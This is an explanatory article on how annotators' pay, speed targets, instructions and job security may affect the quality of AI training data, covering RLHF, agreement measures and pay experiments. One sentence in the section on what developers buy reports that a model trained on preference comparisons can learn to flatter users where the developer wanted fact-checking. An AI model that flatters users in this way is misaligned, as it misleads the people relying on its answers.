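# Do annotators' working conditions affect the quality of AI training data?

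## What annotators do and how data quality is judged

Data annotators are paid to add human judgments to text, images, audio or video so that AI models can learn from them. Some outline pedestrians in street photographs, some pick the better of two chatbot answers, and others write the answers that a chatbot learns to imitate. They usually work for outside contractors, not for the companies that build the models. Their pay ranges from a few cents an item, earned under time pressure, to hundreds of dollars an hour.

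Unions, journalists and labour researchers have mostly written about annotators' working conditions as a matter of fairness, but these conditions may also affect the quality of the data. Someone with 90 seconds to judge a post may well judge it differently from someone with ten minutes, and the model learns from whichever judgment is submitted. How often that happens and whether the usual checks catch it are empirical questions.

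### Three kinds of work

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling, evaluation and production. Labelling means identifying or categorising something, such as drawing a box around every person in an image.

Evaluation means judging an item, either against a written standard or by preference. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, Kirn Gill II describes his job rating search results at the contractor Telus. Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm, and Gill ranks the two sets of results by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages. Chatbot developers ask for the same kind of judgment about two answers to one prompt, and the recorded choice is called a preference comparison.

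Production means making new material. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news site's feature on professionals who train AI, a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya recalls joining a project with several hundred others. They spent hours on each task, writing questions that users might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal.

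### From AI developer to annotator

An AI developer that needs a hundred thousand judgments usually buys them from a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators. The vendor may in turn use subcontractors. GlobalLogic, a vendor whose annotators work on Google projects, employs some of them directly and finds others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Microsoft has its own task platform, UHRS, but annotators reach it through vendors such as Clickworker and Appen, which handle registration and payment. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), an Egyptian annotator said that earnings from UHRS stayed with Clickworker for 39 days before going to PayPal.

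Vendors differ in how they manage people. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outsourcing firms with human supervisors from online platforms that manage workers through software. In both cases, the customer holds most of the bargaining power. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) summarises the findings behind *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by the Dutch non-profit SOMO. SOMO traced at least 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone used 18. Some vendors depend heavily on a single customer (in one example, for 48% of profits), while the customers can choose among vendors.

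Annotators often do not know who the customer is. Katya's managers, for example, spoke only of "the client". The developer receives labels and perhaps some quality statistics, but may never learn how much time annotators had to produce them.

### What developers still buy in 2026

AI models now do part of this work. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the labels in a preference dataset may come from annotators, specialists, another AI model or an automatic check. Researchers who manage annotation projects told Harvey and colleagues that AI annotators tend to make fewer errors than people, but that the AI's errors are harder to explain.

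Programming needs less human grading than most fields, because a computer can test whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. 凤凰网 reported that developers have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write rubrics, which are scoring guides that describe good work in their field. Developers use these rubrics both to teach a model and to grade it. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens the job to designing the bar exam for lawyers.

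Plain preference comparisons have lost some of their appeal for a related reason. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data vendors, describes them as a crude signal from which a model can learn to compliment the user when the developer hoped it would learn to check facts. Developers still buy them, along with many other kinds of work. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a page that collects vacancies from across the industry, listed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. The categories included ordinary annotation, transcription, evaluation, practice environments for AI agents, data for robots and red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its failures).

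Advertised rates are a poor guide to what the lowest-paid annotators earn. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms, told AFP (2025) that a task pays between 5 and 25 US cents. Raymond and colleagues found that Egyptian annotators earned an average of $1.22 an hour. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), but advertised rates can be misleading even for expert work. Mercor, the best-known vendor of such work, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages roughly $133 per contractor per day, which a lawyer paid $400 an hour would earn in twenty minutes.

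Good pay does not guarantee job security either. Katya liked the work at Mercor and thought it paid well, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later.

### How human judgments train a model

Much of this material is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. RLHF usually comes after the model has learned from large amounts of text and from example answers.

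1. Annotators see a prompt and two answers from the model, and choose the better answer.
2. Engineers use those choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score.
3. Engineers adjust the original model by reinforcement learning, so that answers with high scores become more probable and answers with low scores less so.

To turn choices into scores, engineers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical method:

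P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so annotators are predicted to choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the annotator's choice under the formula. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. A vote for B therefore narrows the gap between the scores by the same amount whether the annotator spotted a factual mistake in A or clicked at random.

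The formula does not separate the quality of an answer from the circumstances in which it was judged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that preference labels are judgments people make under particular instructions, in a particular culture and under time pressure, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

### Accuracy, agreement and validity

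People who call a dataset "high quality" can mean quite different things by it.

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a known correct answer. Experts often supply the known answers by labelling a small part of the data. A vendor can mix these items into ordinary work as gold questions, to check annotators without telling them which items count. Accuracy can be measured on only part of the data, because annotators would not be needed if every item already had a known answer. Another limit, which came up in the interviews by Harvey and colleagues, is that gold questions systematically miss errors on the kinds of cases they leave out.

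Agreement is how often annotators give the same label to the same item. It requires no known answers, which explains much of its popularity. Raw agreement can mislead, though. If two annotators each mark 90% of comments as harmless without reading any of them, they will still agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common correction, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

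kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 91% in that situation gives (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of this kind and find no settled threshold for a good score. They say agreement may mean little for preferences or newly written text, where two good annotators can reasonably differ. Researchers could also check whether one annotator gives the same item the same label twice, but only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report this.

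A label is valid if it captures the concept the developer cares about. Harvey and colleagues argue that annotation is a form of measurement, and that agreement between annotators shows at most that a measurement is repeatable, not that it measures the right thing. Their evidence is a review of 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers in North America who had worked on annotation projects. This is good evidence of how research teams judge labels, but much weaker evidence of what it is like to work at a vendor.

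Annotators can agree perfectly and still mislabel the data. In an invented example, a developer wants to find harassment in 100 comments. Twenty are harassing, of which ten contain open insults and ten contain threats in polite language. The guideline tells annotators to flag insults. Three annotators follow it carefully, flag the same ten comments and pass the other 90. Agreement is 100%, kappa is 1 and accuracy is 90%, but the labels miss half of the harassment. More annotators following the same guideline would miss the same comments.

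This is shared error, meaning mistakes that many annotators make in the same direction. Random error differs from annotator to annotator. Suppose instead that the guideline covers threats, but each of the three annotators is tired and misses two of the 20 harassing comments, rarely the same two. Their agreement drops, but a majority vote still recovers nearly all 20, so this batch ends up with better labels than the first despite its lower agreement score.

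Working conditions could plausibly cause both random and systematic mistakes. Tired annotators may make occasional slips throughout the data, while annotators under a tight time limit may all take the same shortcut, such as scanning for rude words.

### How common the conditions are

The relevant working conditions are how and how much annotators are paid, speed targets, the clarity of instructions, job security, and exposure to violent or otherwise harmful material. Annotators may be paid by the hour or per completed item (a piece rate), with or without a bonus for measured accuracy.

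Three recent surveys give some idea of how often annotators experience these working conditions. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 people in the United States between April and July 2025, recruiting them through social media and worker networks, and interviewed 15 of them. Pidoux and colleagues received 81 replies to an online questionnaire that the African Content Moderators Union circulated. Almost all of those who gave a location were in Kenya, and 67 of the 81 were out of work at the time. Seventy-eight were content moderators, of whom only 18 also labelled data. Raymond and colleagues collected 639 complete responses in 2024 by posting their survey as a task for Egyptians on Microworkers and Clickworker.

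| Condition | What respondents reported | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Form of pay | 30% receive pay for time when no tasks are available | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Level of pay | Median of $15 an hour in the US | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| | Average of $1.22 an hour in Egypt | Raymond and colleagues |
| Speed targets | 69% have a target time per task; over half of these say it is often too short for accurate work | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
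| Instructions | 14% find the standards for staying in good standing completely clear | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| | 63.5% name unclear job expectations as a problem | Pidoux and colleagues |
| Job security | Median of one year with the current employer | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| | 24% had contracts of under three months; 11% had no contract | Pidoux and colleagues |
| Harmful material | 70% say their employer asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
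| | 85.7% name high emotional stress as a problem | Pidoux and colleagues |

These figures are not rates for the whole workforce, because nobody has a register of annotators from which to draw a random sample, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to answer a union's questionnaire. The Egyptian survey avoids that bias but covers only two platforms. Vendors, on the other hand, have an interest in presenting the work favourably. According to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators* (2025), a study by Oxford Economics for the vendor Scale AI found that many annotators saw the job as a stepping stone to something better. Still, over half of the surveyed annotators who work to a target time call it too short for accurate work. That result is hard to attribute to sampling alone, and it bears directly on data quality.

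Poor working conditions also tend to occur together. Dias found that Brazilian annotators who checked facts in posts and advertisements for Meta, through Appen, earned about 10 cents a post and had to judge 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. They often judged complex political subjects without adequate training. If their labels were poor, the pay, the pace and the training would all be possible causes.

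## Three views on whether working conditions matter

People who study, buy or sell annotation disagree about whether working conditions affect the data. Some make a business case for good conditions. They think bad conditions produce bad labels, so treating annotators well also gets clients better data. Many engineers and crowdsourcing researchers hold the engineering view, that quality depends on how a client designs and checks the task, and that pay and job security are side issues. Those who hold the third view, the power critique, are mostly sociologists and annotator-organisers. They agree that conditions shape data but object to what clients mean by "quality". Several people in each group accept parts of another group's view.

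### The business case

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2025) argue in their commentary *Better pay, clearer guidance* that AI developers have an "economic incentive to invest" in annotators' pay and instructions, because more accurate labels can lead to better AI systems. Their earlier working paper, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), reports an experiment in which clear rules and an accuracy bonus were associated with higher accuracy. They write there that "it pays off to invest".

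Money might make labels more accurate by giving annotators a reason to take care. Careful labelling takes effort, and a flat rate per item pays the same for a careless label as for a careful one unless someone catches the carelessness. Laux and colleagues also draw on a long-running debate in psychology about whether payment reduces people's own interest in a task. Reviews that pool many studies consistently find that money improves performance on dull work, but their findings on interesting work conflict. Labelling hundreds of photographs is presumably dull. If the effect of pay depends on how dull the work is, pay should matter more for someone drawing boxes around cars than for a physicist who enjoys writing hard questions.

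Denton, Díaz and colleagues at Google make a broader version of the argument in *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021). They write that platforms' pay policies and the imbalance of power between clients and annotators "play a huge role in the quality of work". They cite a 2015 survey in which platform annotators spent 18 unpaid minutes, partly looking for tasks, for every paid hour, and 94% had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Rejections often result from unclear instructions, and annotators usually have no good way to ask what went wrong. Annotators also tend to assume that the client knows best, so when an item is ambiguous they guess what the client would say instead of working out the answer.

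Guidance on responsible sourcing supports the same view. Partnership on AI, an industry-funded non-profit, recommends paying annotators at least the local living wage, and Laux and colleagues think large technology companies could afford to go further. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI (DCAI)* (2022), a set of recommendations for engineers who improve models by improving their data, warns that low pay and tight algorithmic control make annotators' work precarious, which makes the supply of data less reliable.

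Some annotation vendors and annotators agree that working conditions matter. *Beyond Compliance* (2025), a blog post by the data vendor Welo Data, criticises AI companies for treating data creation as "a cost to cut rather than a quality to improve". Turkopticon, an organisation of annotators on Amazon's task marketplace Mechanical Turk, tells clients in *Fair payment* that when they pay fairly, "both sides receive positive results". Both groups have something to gain, since a vendor with higher prices would like buyers to believe that price signals quality, and annotators want higher pay. Neither statement is a measurement, though having an interest in the matter doesn't make either group wrong.

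Turkopticon reports that annotators don't respect clients who offer extremely low rates. On this account, annotators work more carefully for a client who treats them decently, even if no bonus depends on accuracy. Laux and colleagues tested a different mechanism by paying extra to annotators who passed an accuracy threshold. Even if that bonus improved accuracy, it wouldn't show that a higher flat wage, such as a living wage, does the same.

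### The engineering view

Engineers and vendors' managers tend to explain labelling problems differently. Eva, a manager at a data vendor in Bulgaria, told Miceli and Posada, for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), that these problems come from "a lack of understanding of the specific requirements", or from two people reading the same image differently, more than from laziness. If she is right, a client with bad labels should rewrite the guideline and train people on it. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI (DCAI)* likewise recommends a written codebook, and suggests that engineers label some of the data themselves.

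Crowdsourcing researchers have also developed ways to reduce bias from annotators' personal opinions. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju found in 2019 that people with strong views on a topic gave biased labels, even when they were experienced. They called the ability to reduce such bias "crucial in reducing noisy labels and creating higher quality data". Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) quote this line in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* as typical of the research they criticise. Two remedies, neither of which requires raising pay, were to ask annotators how they thought most others would label the item and to remind them that their opinions might affect their judgment. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) reports that asking about other annotators made labels more consistent, which doesn't necessarily make them correct.

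Clients and platforms also control quality by selecting annotators and checking their work. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report that clients commonly choose annotators by their past accuracy, their speed and how seldom they disagree with others. Once work began, the platforms Miceli and Posada studied checked it with gold questions, repeated items and comparisons between annotators.

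Together, these tools support a strong argument that a client who can test every annotator and pool several labels per item doesn't need to know why one person got an item wrong. Whether the cause is tiredness, bad pay or a lack of talent, the person fails the gold questions and leaves the project, or other annotators outvote the mistake. Pay and job security would then affect how many people apply, who they are, how long they stay and how much they label, but would have little effect on the quality of an approved annotator's labels.

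Selecting better annotators can substitute for raising pay only if the pay is already good enough to attract them. Suppose half the applicants to a project label 90% of items correctly and half label 70%, so the average is 80%. A good test that keeps only the better half raises accuracy to 90% without raising pay. But if the pay is so low that the better half never applies, the client is left with people who label 70% correctly, and no test will find anyone better among them.

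In practice, selection is also cruder than this. A common filter admits only annotators who have completed many tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that people need about 2.25 months of full-time, poorly paid work to get past such filters to better-paid tasks. The filter therefore partly selects people who could tolerate two months of bad pay or had no alternative. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), which examined how 52 clients hired annotators on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, found that clients often had naive ideas of who annotators were and relied on improvised tests that ignored the annotators' expertise.

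Engineers make exceptions to this view. All the machine-learning practitioners whom Miceli and Posada interviewed as clients said that platforms were cheaper but that vendors with managed teams delivered better data. They attributed the better data to teams that stayed largely the same throughout a project and to direct contact with the teams' managers. Team stability is a working condition, even if clients think of it as a feature of the vendor.

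The last part of the engineering view is that automation could make the conditions of ordinary labelling much less important. If people label badly when they are bored, tired or badly paid, a model might do the dull part instead. The researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed already credit AI annotators with fewer errors. But people often still have to check the model's labels. Munir and colleagues report that checkers are more likely to approve a plausible machine suggestion than to do the hard thinking that disagreement requires. A checker with a few seconds per item has even less reason to disagree, so conditions may still matter for checking.

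### The power critique

Miceli and Posada think both camps take too much for granted about the correct answer. They studied three platforms that Venezuelans use and a vendor in Argentina, under the pseudonym Alamo. They read 210 sets of task instructions, did 55 interviews with annotators, managers and clients, and observed the work. Their title borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's term *dispositif*, which means a network of rules, habits and tools that makes one way of seeing things look natural. In annotation, the network includes the guideline, the drop-down menu of permitted labels, the accuracy score at the top of the screen and the annotator's fear of losing the job.

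At Alamo, good data meant data that matched the client's expectations exactly. Dean, a machine-learning engineer at a German company, defined bad data for the researchers: "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." He added that the guidelines come from the client's business needs. A Venezuelan annotator called Cecilia recalled being told in training "to think like a machine and not like a human". An engineer could reply that this is just what following a specification means. Miceli and Posada argue that when the specification is wrong, the people best placed to notice have strong reasons to keep quiet.

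Gonzalo, for example, labelled hate speech on one of the platforms. He said that the client would not count a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino reader would see it differently. If he followed his own judgment, the client would mark the label as wrong, and the platform had no way for annotators to send feedback to clients. His other option was to give the answer the client wanted.

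Poverty makes the first two choices risky. The Venezuelan annotators earned between $15 and $60 a week when, by their account, the national minimum wage was around $1 a month. A ban could cost them that income and any earnings they had not yet withdrawn. Olivia, who has diabetes, paid for her insulin with platform work and told the researchers that she couldn't risk losing it. Juan, who said his accuracy was high, lost his account without explanation. He said he didn't ask why in the platform's chat channel because asking questions there gets people banned. So annotators comply, and the client receives labels that match the guideline and one another, with no sign of the objection in the quality statistics.

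Such an omission can be dangerous. One client's guideline for labelling street scenes covered pedestrians sitting on the ground but had no label for people lying there, as homeless people often do. The client eventually added one. Miceli and Posada argue that annotators often spot errors of this kind before clients do, and that the system is "designed to silence workers' voices". Their interviews are better evidence that workers go unheard than that the system was designed for this purpose. A platform might leave out a feedback button just because reading thousands of comments costs money, though the effect on the data would be the same.

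Fear of penalties can also produce agreement directly. The platforms sometimes treated the most common answer as correct, so annotators wrote guides in Spanish to help one another match the majority. The guides also helped with language, since many annotators read little English and the instructions were often in English or badly translated. But if a popular guide contains a mistake, annotators who follow it will make the same error, and a client who checks annotators against one another will take their agreement as a sign of quality.

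Miceli, Posada and Yang criticize research on "worker bias" for assuming that annotators are free enough to let their own opinions into the data. An annotator who risks a ban for departing from the instructions has little freedom to do so, and the bias in the finished labels may well be the client's. They would rather researchers treat annotators' dissent as an asset that can reveal problems with the data.

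Dependence on the client may be only part of the explanation. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) studied annotators employed full-time on fixed salaries, and they also rarely questioned the power of managers and clients over how they interpreted data. Alamo also paid regular salaries, which its annotators had won by organising. Secure pay might make it safer to object, but an annotator still needs someone who will listen and has the authority to change the guideline. *Whose AI Dream?* also reports that rigid hierarchy gave clients higher data quality and faster delivery. This is a problem for the business case, because if obedience produces good scores by the client's own measure, a client who looks only at the scores has no reason to give annotators more say.

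### When quality is the wrong reason

Some critics care more about the annotators themselves than about data quality. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli describes publishing research about annotators for years before realising that it had not changed their conditions. She started the Inquiry so that annotators could investigate their own workplaces. Between 2023 and 2025 the project paid 25 of them as researchers. They chose their own questions and produced 21 works, including comics, documentaries and reports, on subjects such as wage theft and psychological harm. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues say that such research should serve annotators' dignity and their efforts to organise, and neither aim depends on whether labels become more accurate.

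This suggests an objection to the business case, although the Inquiry's founders don't put it in quite these terms. If the reason to pay annotators decently is that their labels improve, then annotators whose labels would not improve have no claim to decent pay. That would include anyone who already labels accurately for $1.22 an hour, the Egyptian average that Raymond and colleagues found, and anyone whose work a model could do equally well. And if constant surveillance raised accuracy, the same reasoning would count in favour of it.

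Better data does not always benefit the people who produce it. Miceli met Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones, and she writes that such drones now patrol their hometowns.

The critics do use the business case when it helps. Miceli and Posada ask why clients would want to improve conditions, and answer that evidence linking cheap labour to poor data could be a strong argument. Miceli also says that two of the Inquiry's films connected exploitative conditions and poor training with the quality of training data. The critics can make this case without much inconsistency, because the argument that persuades a client doesn't have to be the reason the change is right. Laux and colleagues present data quality as an additional reason for fair pay and hope that their results will make outsourcing fairer. The practical danger is that campaigners who win a pay rise by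 promising better data could lose it if the data turns out no better.

### How far the views are compatible

These views are largely compatible. Eva wants annotators to understand the task. Laux and colleagues want clearer rules, and Miceli and Posada want clients to explain what the data is for, which Alamo's annotators said would help them do the work better. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI (DCAI)* recommends both a codebook and fair pay.

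Personal bias and working conditions can also affect the same label. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked 109 annotators on Mechanical Turk to label tweets for hate speech against women. Annotators' politics, personality and sexist attitudes affected how closely their labels matched those of experts, as crowdsourcing researchers would expect. The team then interviewed nine annotators and concluded that working conditions had shaped the labels too. The two causes overlap because pay helps determine who takes the job, and therefore whose opinions enter the data.

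The views conflict over rules. Laux and colleagues had annotators decide whether photographs of building entrances showed barrier-free access. Suppose a client's rule said that any ramp makes an entrance barrier-free. Annotators would apply it quickly and agree with one another, and their accuracy against the client's answers would rise. A wheelchair user might correctly point out that some of the ramps are too steep to climb, but the rule would count that judgment as an error. Laux and colleagues partly accept this, saying that rules can do harm where a variety of judgments is valuable and that looser standards leave room for expertise. But a client who measures only agreement with the rule can't tell whether it has improved the labels or merely stopped people from disagreeing with it.

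### What would settle the disagreement

**Whether pay changes accuracy.** Supporters of the business case expect the same person to label more accurately for better pay. Supporters of the engineering view expect most of the gain to come from different people applying, or from people doing more work. An experiment can separate these explanations by recruiting annotators at one pay rate and then raising the rate for a randomly chosen group. Power critics would also require that the correct answers not come only from the client's guideline, because the experiment would then count obedience to the client as accuracy.

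Pooling several annotators' answers removes one person's slips, but not a wrong answer that a deadline or the threat of a ban pushes everyone towards. Engineers can therefore be right that pooling corrects the mistakes of tired annotators, but wrong to expect the same when annotators are afraid of being banned.

**Whether the errors reach the model.** Developers may discard doubtful labels, pay someone to redo them, or collect so many good labels that the bad ones hardly matter. Any remaining errors could still teach the model unwanted habits. A dataset's accuracy figures can't show whether they did. Finding out requires training models on data produced under different working conditions and comparing how they behave.

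The business case for better working conditions depends on whether they improve labels more than the same money would if spent on another annotator per item, a clearer guideline or an AI model. If they don't, a developer interested only in data quality would have reason to spend the money elsewhere, but the annotators' claim to decent pay would be no weaker.

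## Piece rates, bonuses and wage levels

Two clients can pay the same hourly amount and still give annotators different reasons to hurry. *The Point of No Return* (2026), a paper on deception in the reasoning of language models, reports paying annotators on Mechanical Turk 15 cents for each labelled example. A pilot suggested that an example took about a minute, so the rate came to roughly $9 an hour. An annotator who finishes each example in 30 seconds earns $18 an hour, while someone on a flat wage of $9 an hour earns no more by going faster. So either the form or the amount of pay could affect accuracy even if the other doesn't. The argument for a living wage is about the amount, while the best-known economic theory is about the form.

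### Paying for what can be counted

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure some of them much better than others. If pay depends on what is easy to measure, a sensible worker moves effort there and away from the rest, whether within a single task or between tasks. The paper gives the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. In a lecture covered by MIT Sloan, Holmstrom said that such teachers might spend too little time on skills like creativity, and that a fixed salary would lead to more balanced effort. The model can therefore explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even where output is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to incentives, because that strong response pulls effort away from whatever the employer can't measure.

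Labelling work has at least two aspects, the number of labels and their correctness. Software counts the labels for free, but checking their correctness costs money, so clients usually check only some of them.

Suppose a client pays 10 cents a label. An annotator who works carefully takes 40 seconds per label and gets 90% right. The same annotator working quickly takes 20 seconds and gets 75% right. In an hour, careful work produces 90 labels, 9 of them wrong, and earns $9. Quick work produces 180 labels, 45 of them wrong, and earns $18.

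Now let F be the amount the annotator loses, on average, for each wrong label. Careful work earns 9 − 9F dollars an hour and quick work earns 18 − 45F. Care pays better only if

9 − 9F > 18 − 45F, which means F > 0.25.

If the client's checks catch one error in ten, careful work pays better only when each caught error costs the annotator more than $2.50, the pay for 25 labels. Withholding the 10 cents for a wrong label is far too small a penalty. Careful annotators still make mistakes, so the penalty lowers their pay too. At exactly $2.50 per caught error, an average of 25 cents per error, careful and less careful annotators both earn $6.75 an hour, a quarter less than the $9 the careful annotator earned without the penalty.

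Platforms can also impose larger penalties. A rejected task can lower an annotator's approval rating, which many clients use to filter workers, and a ban ends the annotator's income from the platform. Someone who expects to earn thousands of dollars there has much more than $2.50 to lose. The threat of losing that income may be one reason piece-rate labels are often better than you would expect from the arithmetic, though it relies on the same fear that Miceli and Posada blame for annotators' silence about bad guidelines.

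A bonus has to depend on the share of labels that are correct. An extra cent for every correct label would widen the quick worker's pay advantage here, because the quick worker produces 135 correct labels an hour and the careful worker only 81. Suppose the client paid the bonus only to annotators who were more than 85% accurate, and could measure accuracy perfectly. Careful work would earn more than quick work only if the bonus exceeded 10 cents a label, which would more than double the rate.

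An hourly wage removes the reason to hurry but adds no financial reason to be careful. The annotators in the example also care only about money, which is unlikely to be true of real annotators, so experiments are needed to measure how much these incentives matter in practice.

Piece rates work well in some jobs. A 2000 study of the Safelite Glass Corporation found that the firm became 44% more productive when it switched its windscreen installers from hourly wages to piece rates. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) points out that company policy discouraged installers from doing shoddy work to save time. Customers are also likely to come back and complain about a badly fitted windscreen, which seldom happens with a wrong label.

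AI data projects still use piece rates, sometimes in elaborate forms. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a project that tests language models in many languages, offered contributors of exam questions either money or co-authorship of the paper. Those who chose money were paid from $0.50 per question-and-answer pair in the smallest tier (300 to 500 pairs) to $0.70 in the largest. They also got an extra $0.05 per pair for exams that needed manual processing, and a bonus of 5% or 10% of the total for covering more subjects. After 2,000 pairs, the pay dropped to $50 for each further thousand, or $0.05 per pair.

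The formula rewards contributors for supplying many pairs, working with awkward source documents, and covering several subjects. It has no term for accuracy, so any pressure to be accurate must come from elsewhere. The subject bonus is a sensible use of the multitasking idea, since the project wanted variety and could count it.

### The same wage paid in three ways

Mao and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of how the form of pay affects annotators' work. They used a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A planet that passes in front of its star blocks a little of the light, so a graph of the star's brightness shows a dip. Annotators on Mechanical Turk saw graphs of about 1,600 measurements taken over about 35 days, and drew a box around any dip that a planet might have caused. The researchers had added simulated dips to 250 of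 the 1,000 graphs, so they knew the right answers for those.

Annotators were randomly assigned to be paid per graph, per dip marked or per minute. Accuracy did not affect their pay. To prevent obvious abuse, the software required at least five seconds on each graph, allowed no more than eight marks per graph and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity.

Equalising the hourly pay was difficult. In a pilot, Mao and colleagues set the rates so that annotators who behaved like the volunteers would earn $4.80 an hour under any of the three pay schemes. The paid annotators worked much faster than the volunteers, and those paid per mark also drew more boxes. The per-mark group earned $10.99 an hour, the per-graph group $8.06 and the per-minute group $4.80. Some annotators made more than $30 an hour, and annotators began comparing their pay on discussion forums. The researchers then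 cut the two piece rates, asked people not to discuss the task, and ran the experiment again with 356 new annotators, who went through more than 17,000 graphs.

| | Per dip marked | Per graph | Per minute | Unpaid volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | $0.0197 | $0.0331 | $0.08 | none |
| Average hourly earnings | $4.80 | $5.58 | $4.80 | none |
| Seconds per graph | 28 | 21 | 35 | 50 |
| Marks per graph | 1.90 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
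| Precision | 0.635 | 0.660 | 0.713 | 0.656 |
| Recall | 0.485 | 0.454 | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Precision is the share of marks that were real dips, and recall is the share of real dips that annotators marked. Each group did more of what it was paid for. The group paid per graph worked through the graphs fastest and missed the most dips. The group paid per mark drew the most boxes, and more of them were wrong. The group paid per minute took the longest and had higher precision and recall than the other two paid groups.

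The per-graph group earned about 16% more per hour than the other two, so its results reflect the amount of pay as well as the form. This is unlikely to explain why the group missed more dips, since higher pay would have had to make people less careful. The study's clearest evidence that the form of pay matters by itself comes from the per-mark and per-minute groups, which earned practically the same but had precision of 0.635 and 0.713 respectively.

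Some of the per-minute group's extra time was idle. On average, its members were inactive for about 15% of the session, compared with about 10% in the other groups. They still spent much longer looking at each graph than the per-graph group did. The extra time also made their work more expensive, at roughly 4.6 cents a graph compared with 3.3 for the per-graph group.

The results also depended on how hard the dips were to see. The per-minute group found the most dips when they were easy, but the per-mark group and the volunteers found more of the hardest ones. Workers paid per mark have a reason to mark doubtful dips, some of which are caused by planets. A client who would rather throw out false marks than miss a planet might reasonably choose to pay per mark for the hardest graphs. The per-graph group did worst on the hardest dips, and per-graph pay is the closest of the three to the standard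 arrangement on annotation platforms.

Annotators behaved better than simple theory predicts. None covered the graphs in boxes when paid per mark or sat idle when paid by the minute. When Mao and colleagues asked annotators why they had stopped, a substantial number said they were worried about the quality of their work. Some feared that the client would reject it and damage their approval rating, while others didn't want to submit bad data.

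The experiment was limited to beginners who had seen a short tutorial, and to sessions of at most an hour. Mao and colleagues warn that other tasks might give different results. Finding small dips in a noisy graph is more like outlining objects in photographs than choosing the better of two essays.

### Whether higher pay improves labels

Early experiments found that higher pay didn't improve the quality of annotators' work. In 2009 Mason and Watts paid annotators on Mechanical Turk a fixed sum per task, at different rates, and let them do as many tasks as they liked. The tasks included putting images in order and finding words in a jumble of letters. As Mao and colleagues summarise the results, people on higher rates did more tasks but didn't do them any better. Rogstadius and colleagues reported a similar result in 2011. Mason and Watts also compared piece rates with quotas, under which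 annotators got paid only after finishing a whole bundle of tasks, and found that quotas drew more effort.

This is roughly what we would expect from the 10-cent example. If the client doubles the rate to 20 cents, careful work earns $18 an hour and quick work earns $36. The extra pay for hurrying also doubles, so the average penalty needed to make careful work worthwhile rises from 25 cents per error to 50 cents.

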